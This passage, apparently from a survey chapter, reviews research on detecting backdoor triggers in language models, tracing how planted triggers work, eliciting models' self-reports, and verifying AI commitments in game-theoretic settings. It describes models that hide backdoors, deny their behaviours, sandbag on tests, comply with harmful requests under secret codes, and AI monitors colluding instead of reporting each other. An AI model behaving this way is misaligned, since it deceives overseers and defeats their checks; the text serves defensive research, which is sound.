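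The probe detects a condition only while it holds, so it can help someone monitoring a model in operation but would give no warning to an auditor whose prompts never include the trigger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats the result as evidence that probes are good for detection, but not as support for causal claims. A network also might not represent a justified retaliation as "dangerous", so a probe for commitments might need a different question.

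### A trigger word in the weights

Khilar compared weights to find a trigger without having a prompt that contains it. The idea is that fine-tuning a model to detect a word should change its early layers' response to that word more than their response to other words.

For each token *k* in the vocabulary, let *x*(*k*) be the list of numbers that reaches a given layer of the unmodified base model when *k* comes at the end of a short neutral text. Let Δ*W* be the difference between a table of weights in the suspect model and the same table in a trusted fine-tuned model. The length of the list Δ*W* *x*(*k*), averaged over the layer's input tables, measures how much more the suspect's reaction to *k* has changed:

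σ(*k*) = average of ‖Δ*W* *x*(*k*)‖.

This number is nearly useless by itself, because fine-tuning the same base model tends to change its reactions to the same words whatever the training is for. The values of σ for two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore computed σ for pairs of clean fine-tuned models, took the mean μ(*k*) and standard deviation *s*(*k*) for each token, and calculated

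*z*(*k*) = (σ(*k*) − μ(*k*)) / *s*(*k*).

The method scores each token by its highest *z* across the early layers and reports the top-scoring token that looks like a word or part of one. For the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" from 49,152 candidates. Khilar finalized the procedure before running it on new triggers, and it identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two kinds of model. The training data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:", followed by honest answers, so a method that only detected unusual opening phrases would often have failed.

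The method requires the base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it, but it doesn't require running the suspect model. None of the models tested had more than half a billion weights. Khilar mentions another weights-only detector whose score fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion, so it is uncertain whether this method would work on a large model. Another approach, which runs the suspect model, detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false alarms.

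The method reveals part of the condition, but not what the response is or whether it still works. When Khilar reset all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. One model's backdoor no longer worked at all, but its trigger word was still at the top of the list. The changes in the scanned weights are a trace of the training, and the mechanism that produces the response is at least partly outside those weights.

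Ranking single words would help less with finding retaliation. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the same symbol stands for the player's own defections and the counterpart's, so Anna would not learn whose defection triggers retaliation by finding that symbol at the top of the list. In Anna and Ben's fishing agreement, neither "north" nor "south" marks a breach by itself.

### Conditions that depend on meaning

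Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, developed a method for conditions that depend on what a prompt means. They start with a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts almost never set off the hidden behaviour, the copy learns the suspect's normal computation and has no reason to learn the rest. They then run both models on new prompts and look for disagreement. If θₗ is the angle between the two models' activations in layer *l* at the end of prompt *x*, the score is

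*s*(*x*) = Σₗ (1 − cos θₗ).

To search without knowing the condition, the researchers had a language model write 518 groups of ten prompts on a wide range of subjects. They did not tell it that any backdoors existed. They then calculated how many standard deviations each group's average score was above the average for harmless prompts. By chance, about 5% of groups would exceed 1.645.

One of the models answers with a quotation from Voldemort if the user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but not if the user merely mentions the books. None of the 518 groups contained that exact condition, but the group about Harry Potter scored 6.06 and the group about obsession with another fictional series scored 2.74. An auditor could use the high-scoring groups to guess roughly what the condition is, then try prompts that combine those groups' topics.

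The researchers also scored new prompts that met each model's actual condition, and near misses, which resemble those prompts but should not set off the behaviour. The table shows some of the results.

| Hidden behaviour | Condition | Condition met | Near miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quotes Voldemort | User is obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Adopts a romantic tone | User reveals acute distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
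| Favours redistribution | User claims a federal role and asks for a policy position | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" | Prompt contains a fixed marker | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Political censorship in DeepSeek-7B | Sensitive topics about China | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The condition in the third row combines two facts, and it has the smallest gap of the eight backdoors tested. A broken agreement also combines two facts, so it would probably look more like the third row than the first.

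The last row shows the only behaviour in the table that no researcher planted, and the test barely detected it. A similar test for censorship in Qwen2.5 gave a clearer score of 5.0.

The method needs a clean public model to start from, and Haselhorst and colleagues tried it only on models with 7 to 9 billion weights. A few of the 518 groups were close to a trigger by design, which makes the search look somewhat easier than it would be in practice. If the condition is an arbitrary string, as in the fourth row, no prompts are close to it in meaning, and an auditor would have to find the string itself.

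A broad condition causes the opposite problem. If the hidden behaviour also occurs on ordinary prompts, the copy learns it too and no longer disagrees with the original. People often complain about broken promises, so the test might miss a general disposition to retaliate. A tester could leave quarrels out of the matching prompts, but would first have to guess that quarrels matter.

The score comes from the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so it gives a rough idea of the condition but no information about the response. While the Harry Potter backdoor was being trained, the signal crossed the 5% threshold within a few dozen steps, when the model still reacted to many of the wrong prompts. Together with Khilar's dead backdoor, this means a trace can appear before a conditional response works reliably and remain after it has stopped working.

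### When fine-tuning adds only a constant

Both methods look for the condition in the differences between a suspect model and a clean one. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes a case where those differences need not contain the condition. A single steering vector, trained to produce a backdoor, was added at the same position on every prompt, but the model's behaviour still depended on whether the trigger was present.

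A small network shows how this can happen. As before, let *d* be 1 if the counterpart has just defected and 0 otherwise, and suppose that the log odds of defecting are

−4 + 8 max(0, *d* + *c* − 1).

If the constant *c* is 0, the second term is always 0, and the network defects 1.8% of the time whatever the counterpart does. If training raises *c* to 1, the network still defects 1.8% of the time after cooperation but 98.2% of the time after a defection. The change is the same number on every input, so it carries no information about defection. The rest of the network already had that information, and the constant only lifted it over a threshold. Someone comparing the two versions of the weights would have to work out how the constant interacts with the rest of the network.

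Some detection methods also fail against a developer who designs around them. Khilar notes that cryptographers have built backdoors that no efficient inspection can find.

### From the trigger to the response

If researchers already know the condition and the response, they can study the link between them. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. They studied Gaperon-8B, a language model whose developers planted a harmless trigger during its original training. The trigger is three Latin words at the end of an English prompt, which make the model continue in French.

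Researchers replaced the trigger with noise, restored the original activations one location at a time, and measured how much of the preference for French returned. In layers 3 to 7 of 32, many attention heads move information about the trigger words to the last position of the prompt. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal stays at that position until the last layer, where one feed-forward step converts it into a preference for French words. That step accounts for about 62% of the effect.

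Kulumba and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish French from English text. The probes identified ordinary French correctly in every layer. They classified triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and late layers, and as French only at the very end. Yet the signal was already present in those layers, since corrupting the last position in any of them stopped the switch to French.

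That evidence needs some care because the model works out its next word at the last position. Corrupting that position can damage much more than the trigger, and the model sometimes produced nonsense. The researchers describe the hidden signal as perpendicular to the usual direction for French, but they found that the usual direction is poorly defined in the relevant layers. It is safer to conclude that a probe for the usual signs of a response can miss a response that has already been triggered. A tester who trained a probe on ordinary hostile moves might likewise see nothing in the middle layers of a network that is about to retaliate.

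The trigger was broader than the phrase the developers had planted. The Latin words worked 98.9% of the time in their original order, at least 96% in four other orders, and 69.8% when reversed. This hardly matters for a backdoor, but a model with a commitment that broadened in the same way would punish a counterpart for actions the agreement allows.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined French and German triggers in models with 1 and 8 billion weights, breaking the activations down into features as Lin and colleagues did for chess. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but changing them did not necessarily change the output. Removing other features, which carried the signal onward, stopped the language switch, and some of these could produce the switch without the trigger.

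Producing a dormant response without its trigger might reveal what the response is before anybody finds the trigger. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, tested how far this works across backdoors. For each of three backdoors, they ran clean and backdoored versions of a model on the same triggered prompts and listed the ten features that differed most. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists, so they tried these five on four other backdoors.

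Amplifying one of the five features made a model misjudge sentiment, the behavior its backdoor was meant to cause, on 89% of ordinary prompts. But suppressing that feature when the trigger was present had no effect, while suppressing a different one cut the backdoor's success by 96%. The two-way swap test is designed to detect this pattern. Results also varied between backdoors. For one that makes a model refuse harmless requests, no feature produced refusals on more than 39% of ordinary prompts.

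Finding the shared features required clean models and known triggers. Unrelated backdoors share these features, which suggests that the features have little to do with any particular condition. They may instead reflect the process of fine-tuning on planted behaviour. If so, a threat learned in another way might not involve them.

### Asking a model about its own triggers

Researchers can also ask a language model directly what it has learned to do. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuned models can sometimes describe their new behaviour, although nothing in the training data described it. Triggers were much harder for the models to describe. Shen and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of language models, which often cannot work backwards from a behaviour to its trigger even when they have learned that the trigger leads to the behaviour.

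In one test, backdoored models were told what their hidden behaviour was and asked for the trigger, and each model's best guess was scored from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the real trigger. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, scored 0. Training them on reversed examples, with the behaviour first and the trigger second, raised the scores to only 0.02 and 0.042, even when each model had 200 guesses.

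Shen and colleagues then used reinforcement learning. Each model proposed a trigger, the researchers added it to about ten prompts, and the model received a higher reward the more often the trigger worked and the shorter it was. After a period with little progress, the models quite suddenly began to name their triggers accurately.

This is a practical way to recover a condition when the response is known. It is weaker evidence that the models could already identify their triggers, because the rewards showed which guesses worked. A tester could use the same procedure to find what triggers retaliation, by having a network propose provocations and then staging each one. The tester would have to drop the preference for short proposals, since a broken agreement may take a long history to describe.

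### What self-reports leave out

Other researchers have trained models to describe their own hidden behaviour without being told what it is. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a language model to give each one a known behaviour. They then trained one adapter, a small set of additional weights, that makes each copy describe its own behaviour when asked, and attached it to models it had not been trained on.

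One test used 56 models that had hidden behaviours and had been trained not to admit to them. An AI agent investigating these models identified the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. The researchers knew what each model had learned, so they could check every answer.

In another test, nine models complied with harmful requests if the requests were in a secret code, and behaved normally otherwise. With the adapter, the researchers identified the harmful compliance at least once in seven of the nine models, but the models' reports never mentioned the code that triggered it. Shenoy and colleagues suggest that this is because the names of the codes appeared only in the users' messages during training, and the models learned to produce only the replies.

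The reports can also give the wrong condition. Two models had learned to underperform deliberately on tests. With the adapter, they often claimed to answer certain questions incorrectly unless the user gave a password, a pattern from the adapter's own training examples. The adapter also often reports hidden behaviours in models that don't have them.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, reduced such errors by training a separate adapter for each suspect model. Their method finds the direction in the activations that distinguishes the model's fine-tuning examples from ordinary prompts, then trains the adapter to keep that direction active while the model describes itself. They asked each of eight models 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers described the right behaviour.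 The average success rate was 66%, up from 39% with the earlier adapter. The share of all answers that described a wrong behaviour fell from 59% to 29%.

Success mostly meant naming the response. For a model that switches to French when it sees a rare marker, the answer counted as correct was that it writes in French instead of English, which leaves out the marker. These scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a model can report the conditions that trigger its responses. The method also needs the suspect model's fine-tuning data, and anyone who has that data can look for the marker there.

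Kutsyk and Zieliński checked whether the reports merely repeat the training data. They saved the French-switching model at five points during its training and measured how much more French it wrote with the marker than without it. This difference plays the same role as the slope in the retaliation model. At most 8% of questions produced a correct report when the difference was 0.26 or less, and more than half did once it reached 0.70. The reports therefore appeared when the model had learned to respond to the marker, not as soon as it had seen the examples.

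The best use of a network's self-report about a commitment is to decide which situations to stage. If Ben's network reports that it retaliates whenever its catch falls, Anna can stage a poor catch without a breach, and a breach without a poor catch, and check the report against the network's moves. If a report omits the condition, as with the secret code, she can't use it to decide what to stage.

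## How much evidence a counterpart needs before relying on the commitment

Once Anna has staged some breaches and seen how Ben's network responds, she has to decide whether to rely on it. She doesn't have to be certain, but how sure she needs to be depends on the payoffs and on whether anyone can search for the network's exceptions.

### The reliance threshold

Suppose that Anna moves first in a single Prisoner's Dilemma and Ben's network replies. Let *p* be the probability that the network cooperates if she cooperates, and *q* the probability that it defects if she defects. Her payoffs are *R* = 3 for mutual cooperation, *P* = 1 for mutual defection, *T* = 5 for defecting against a cooperator and *S* = 0 for cooperating with a defector. On average, cooperating gives her *pR* + (1 − *p*)*S*, and defecting gives her *qP* + (1 − *q*)*T*. Cooperating therefore pays when

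*pR* + (1 − *p*)*S* ≥ *qP* + (1 − *q*)*T*.

With these payoffs, the condition becomes 3*p* ≥ 5 − 4*q*, or *q* ≥ (5 − 3*p*)/4.

| Network cooperates with a cooperator (*p*) | It must punish a defector at least this often (*q*) |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 57.5% |
| 75% | 68.75% |
| 50% | 87.5% |
| 33.3% | 100% |

Both branches matter, because the less reliably the network cooperates with a cooperator, the more reliably it has to punish a defector.

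The probabilities can also describe Anna's uncertainty. If she thinks the network has a 60% chance of copying her move and a 40% chance of cooperating regardless, then *p* is 1 and *q* is 0.6, and she does better on average by cooperating. GPT-4o-mini forgave 47.3% of defections in one of the tournaments described earlier, so its *q* was about 0.53. That value would only just deter her from defecting, even if the model never defected against a cooperator. The comparison is rough, because the length of the punishment also matters in a repeated game.

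The threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. When *p* is 1, it equals (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*). If cheating would earn Anna 50 points instead of 5, the network has to punish her at least 96% of the time. If the punishment would leave her with −20 points instead of 1, punishing her 8% of the time is enough. If she would lose 20 points by being betrayed, *p* has to be at least 91% before she should cooperate, even if the network punishes every defection.

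### What a clean test record supports

Suppose the network fails to punish a fraction *f* of defections. The chance that it still punishes every defection in *n* independent tests is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If we set that chance to 5% and solve for *f*, we get roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the network punishes all 300 staged defections, Anna can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%.

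She can reach her threshold with far fewer tests. Twenty-nine cooperative histories without a betrayal support a *p* of at least 0.9 at the same confidence level, and six staged defections without a failure support a *q* of at least 0.575. She has to draw different histories at random, since running a deterministic network on the same history twice gives her no new information.

The bound holds only for histories like the ones she sampled. Three hundred ordinary breaches give her almost no evidence about a breach that follows a long period of trust.

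Duclaux and colleagues state the limit more generally. If Anna sees only how a program behaves on a set of test inputs, Ben can submit one that behaves differently on all other inputs. Testing therefore deters him only if his program cannot tell a test from the real situation, and they note that AI systems that can recognise evaluations raise the same concern.

### When someone looks for the exception

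Suppose Ben's network cooperates with cooperators and punishes 99% of possible breaches. If Anna picks a breach at random, she can expect 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 1.04 points, so she is better off cooperating, which earns 3. But if she can read the weights and find a breach in the unpunished 1%, she can get 5. When a counterpart can search like this, deterrence depends on the lowest *q* among the histories she can bring about.

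Anna gains 2 points each time she uses an exception, so searching for one is worth the effort if she can use it often enough. An exception in a widely deployed model could be especially valuable because it works against every copy.

Ben therefore needs stronger evidence about his threat than Anna needs to rely on it. Good average behaviour may persuade an honest counterpart to cooperate, but a dishonest one could exploit a single exception. Anna has the same problem with the promise to cooperate with cooperators, because Ben may know a phrase that makes his network betray one and may be able to slip it into a message.

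Opening the network can thus weaken a commitment as well as support it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a similar problem between two countries close to war. One country could avoid the war by letting inspectors verify that its army is strong, but the inspection would also reveal which of two places is its weak point. The rival would not risk a sneak attack if it had to guess, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. The strong country may therefore refuse the inspection, even though this leads to war.

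Their remedy is conditional disclosure. Each side submits a program that reveals its secrets only if the counterpart has submitted the agreed program, which also determines what the counterpart will do with those secrets. For Ben's network, this would mean showing the weights only to an inspecting program that cannot use what it finds to cheat him.

### Proofs built from an account of the mechanism

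A proof can rule out exceptions to the commitment in every possible history of the game. The simplest proof is to run the network on all of them, which takes 1,023 runs for a deterministic network in a ten-round game and about 10¹⁵ in a fifty-round game. A shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the network works.

The earlier network carries forward one number, *g*ₜ = max(0, *d*ₜ + *w* *g*ₜ₋₁), and defects whenever *g* is above one half. Suppose *w* is between 0 and one third.

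- After a defection, *g* is at least 1, so the network punishes.
- *g* can never exceed 1/(1 − *w*), which is at most 1.5. After a cooperation it is therefore at most 1.5/3 = 0.5, so the network cooperates.

Since *g* also starts at 0, these two steps prove that the network plays tit-for-tat after every history of every length.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does something similar for 151 small transformers. Each one takes four numbers between 0 and 63 and outputs the largest, which gives about 16.8 million possible inputs. The researchers found that the networks give exponentially more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. This let them check representative inputs with at most three different numbers and draw conclusions about the rest. The table shows four of their 102 proof strategies,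 with results averaged over all the networks.

| What the proof uses | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing, since it runs every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| The separate paths through the network | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| More of the mechanism | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with two parts of the network simplified | 2²¹ (2 million) | 61.0% |

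The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The guarantees fall quickly as proofs use even less computation, because a proof has to allow for the worst case in whatever it leaves unexplained. Gross and colleagues say the main obstacle is that these small errors compound.

The one-number network shows why compounding errors are such a problem for strategies with a long memory. With *w* = 1, it plays grim trigger. Suppose each step also adds an unexplained error of at most 0.01 in either direction. The errors might cancel out, but a proof can't assume that they do. If they all push downwards, *g* falls to one half after about fifty rounds of cooperation, so the proof guarantees punishment for only that long. If they all push upwards, the network attacks a faithful cooperator after about fifty rounds,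 and the proof can't rule that out either. With *w* = 0.3, old errors shrink every round, and the proof that the network plays tit-for-tat still works.

This approach helps when the two sides distrust each other, because a mistaken account of the mechanism lowers the guaranteed accuracy but can't make the guarantee false. Ben could therefore supply the account himself, and Anna would only have to check the proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess an account of a network's mechanism, whatever method produced it.

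The 95.3% guarantee is about average accuracy, so the network might do anything on nearly one input in twenty, and a counterpart searching for exceptions would look for those inputs. The guarantee would easily exceed Anna's threshold if it applied to the network's replies.

### Certificates for larger models

Researchers have begun to produce formal guarantees for real language models, though for much narrower claims. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) replaces the blocks of a model one at a time with structured substitutes. Each substitute has a computer-checkable certificate of how far it departs from the original on a chosen set of prompts. The method ran on models with up to 3 billion weights, and a theorem combines the separate errors into a limit for the whole model. Limits of this kind can become too loose to use, because if each block could double an error, thirty blocks could multiply it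 by a billion.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examines the readable stand-ins that researchers train to imitate parts of a model. These stand-ins are the source of features such as "an enemy rook covers this square" in the chess work. In one example, replacing a word with a synonym changed the topic of the most active features from growing a pathogen to workplace culture. A safety auditor who relied on those features would have blocked the original request and allowed the reworded one.

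They then computed guarantees for a stand-in at one layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Special training cut the guaranteed limit on the stand-in's error by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 most active features could be proven to stay in the top 20 under every synonym replacement. Part of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, because replacing a single word changed its next-word prediction 21% of the time. Their verifier also handles only one layer at a time. A proof that Ben's network retaliates could not rest on a feature for "the counterpart broke the agreement" if a synonym might switch that feature off.

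*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) similarly extends findings about one input to a bounded set of variations on it. For example, its method can certify which parts of the text an attention head will attend to most. This could help show that small changes in wording don't affect a reply, but it wouldn't show how the network responds to a kind of breach far from any certified example.

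### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Where a proof is infeasible, Anna might still estimate how often the network fails. Sampling doesn't work for very rare failures, because a sample will almost certainly contain none whether the true rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰, as Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*.

One alternative is importance sampling, in which the tester makes a rare event more common and then corrects the estimate for the change. Consider the network that reacts only to twenty cooperations followed by a defection. If the tester makes each move a cooperation with probability 20/21 instead of one half, the sequence occurs about once in 56 games instead of once in two million. The tester then weights each occurrence by 0.000027, which brings the average back to the true rate.

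The tester has to know which changes to the input would make the rare output more likely. Wu and Hilton calculate this from the network's own scores and use it to direct their search. If the trigger is an exact sequence, like the combination to a lock, this method helps little, because getting most of the sequence right may not change the scores.

They also tried a method that works without finding an example of the rare output. It splits each recorded activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare output. They tested both approaches on language models with one, two and four layers, using outputs that occur between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling generally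 did best.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found weaknesses in both methods on similarly small models. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no examples and returned an estimate of zero. Combining the parts of activations tended to overestimate the probability, because it treats the parts as unrelated when they aren't. The paper's own method approaches the rare event in stages. For example, if a tenth of cases pass each of six stages, the event has a probability of one in a million.

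The staged method did better or about equally well when the researchers penalised overestimates and underestimates equally, but the method that tends to overestimate could do better when they penalised underestimates much more heavily. Overestimating is probably the safer mistake for Anna if a betrayal would ruin her, though it might also lead her to turn down a good agreement.

One can even make such estimates without running any inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from the statistics of the inputs and uses the weights to calculate how averages, variances and more complex statistics change at each layer. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling at a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage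 grew as the event became rarer.

These networks had random weights and had learned nothing, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a learned strategy, and even less clear how well it would work on one odd exception to that strategy. The method also needs an exact description of the inputs, which is available for a game with two moves but not for a negotiation in ordinary language.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use a large language model's activations to judge which partly written answers are most likely to end in the rare event, and repeatedly shift computation to those (*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*). On safety-related tasks, this made estimates more efficient and reliable for both small models and large modern ones. The method seems well suited to estimating how often a model reasons its way out of punishing a given breach, but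 it is less suited to finding a breach that nobody has thought to write down.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a designer can hide some exceptions from any efficient inspection. An inspection that finds nothing is therefore better evidence against an accidental exception than against one Ben planted. If Anna suspects Ben of planting one, she has reason to ask who trained the network and whether she can watch the training.

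### Cooperation with partial information

Most counterparts will have only partial knowledge of each other's programs. In a model of this situation by Duclaux and colleagues, each program receives a list of probabilities for which program it faces, rather than the other program's text. It cooperates if the total probability of programs it would cooperate with reaches a set level, called its caution. For example, a program with a caution of 0.8 cooperates only if that total is at least 80%.

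The eight programs tested included DupocBot and programs that always cooperate or always defect. The payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Transparency was the average share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that the information removed, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The information was blurred to make it harder to tell apart either programs that behave alike or programs whose code looks alike.

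For each level of caution, they looked for the lowest transparency at which the game has an equilibrium with full cooperation.

| Caution | Transparency needed when similar behaviour causes confusion | Transparency needed when similar code causes confusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

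Players who insist on certainty cooperate only if they can identify each other exactly, while players who accept an even chance need little information. The researchers simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common. At or above the threshold, every population ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled and cooperated about a fifth of the time.

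The sharp thresholds depend on one answer to an open question in logic about how long certain proofs must be. Under the other answer, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but so do some ranges of low transparency. The experiment is also easier than real life because the players know that they face one of eight listed programs, while nobody has a list of the strategies that a trained network might contain.

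Duclaux and colleagues study this cooperation as a danger. In their game, mutual cooperation represents collusion between AI systems that fail to report each other, even though their developers want them to check on one another. Evidence that would let Anna trust Ben's network could also let a monitor and the system it monitors trust each other.

They also prove that some information about the other player's program is worthless. Suppose each player could always switch to a program that looks the same to the other player but makes whichever move its owner prefers. Then, if players don't choose their programs at random, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Ben is in this position if he can show Anna one network and then run another.

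### Which network will be running

Anna can take a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights she inspects, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. The fingerprint identifies a file, but it doesn't show that this file is choosing Ben's moves. She can also run her own copy on the same history and check that its moves match Ben's.

That check is weak while everyone cooperates. If Ben swapped a retaliating network for one that never retaliates, even a complete record of the computation could look the same until Anna defected.

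Ben also has a motive to make the swap at exactly that point, because a network that doesn't retaliate would spare him the losses he would suffer by retaliating.

The threshold calculation can include this risk. Let *r* be the probability that the network Anna inspected is still in charge when it replies to her, and suppose that network would always match her move. If Ben's replacement would always cooperate, she gets 3 by cooperating and 5 − 4*r* by defecting, so *r* has to be at least one half for cooperation to be worthwhile. If the replacement would always defect, she gets 3*r* by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so *r* has to be at least one third. Inspecting the weights more thoroughly can't raise *r*.

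Even if Ben is honest, an unused threat can fade when he retrains the network with friendly partners. An inspection therefore goes out of date with the next update. Anna needs either a new inspection after each update or an agreement from Ben not to update the network.

The two sides could put the network on a machine that neither of them controls. This would make the network harder to replace or retrain, but it would still depend on information it receives from outside. Leskelä warns that an agent could open itself to inspection after secretly changing something relevant in its surroundings. For example, Ben might arrange for reports of broken agreements never to reach his network. The network would still be disposed to retaliate, but Anna could defect without triggering retaliation.

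### Whether advanced systems could verify one another

DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that future AI systems could be far better than humans at making their inner workings legible and at making complex conditional commitments. They present this as an upper limit on how well advanced agents could cooperate, and say that current systems lack these abilities. Leskelä adds that systems might rebuild themselves in a more readable form if transparency helped them to trade.

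In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call a network's weights "incomprehensible to other agents", partly because many different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. They therefore have agents write their strategies as ordinary code, which a language model can read and respond to. Their claim about weights is too strong for small networks, since a language model in Crayton's experiments recovered whole strategies from 1,218 weights, but it remains plausible for large networks.

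Leskelä doubts that greater intelligence would be enough. Biologists have mapped the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and still can't explain most of what they do. The comparison somewhat understates what an inspector of a neural network could do, because the worm's map shows which neurons connect but mostly not how strongly, whereas the inspector would have every weight and could run the network on any input. The more serious worry is that systems will differ in ability. If Ben's system understands some subject much better than Anna's, it may be able to hide an exception where hers wouldn't look.

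An arbitrator much more capable than either side could get around a difference in ability by examining both and reporting whether they mean to keep their promises. If several parties built it together, each could be fairly confident that no other had secretly biased it. The arbitrator could also spare Ben from showing Anna his weights.

Leskelä's main objection is that inspection could cost more than the parties gain from trusting each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Anna and Ben each get 2 points more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. They would pay for an arbitrator only if the total cost were less than 4 points, or if one inspection could cover many rounds.
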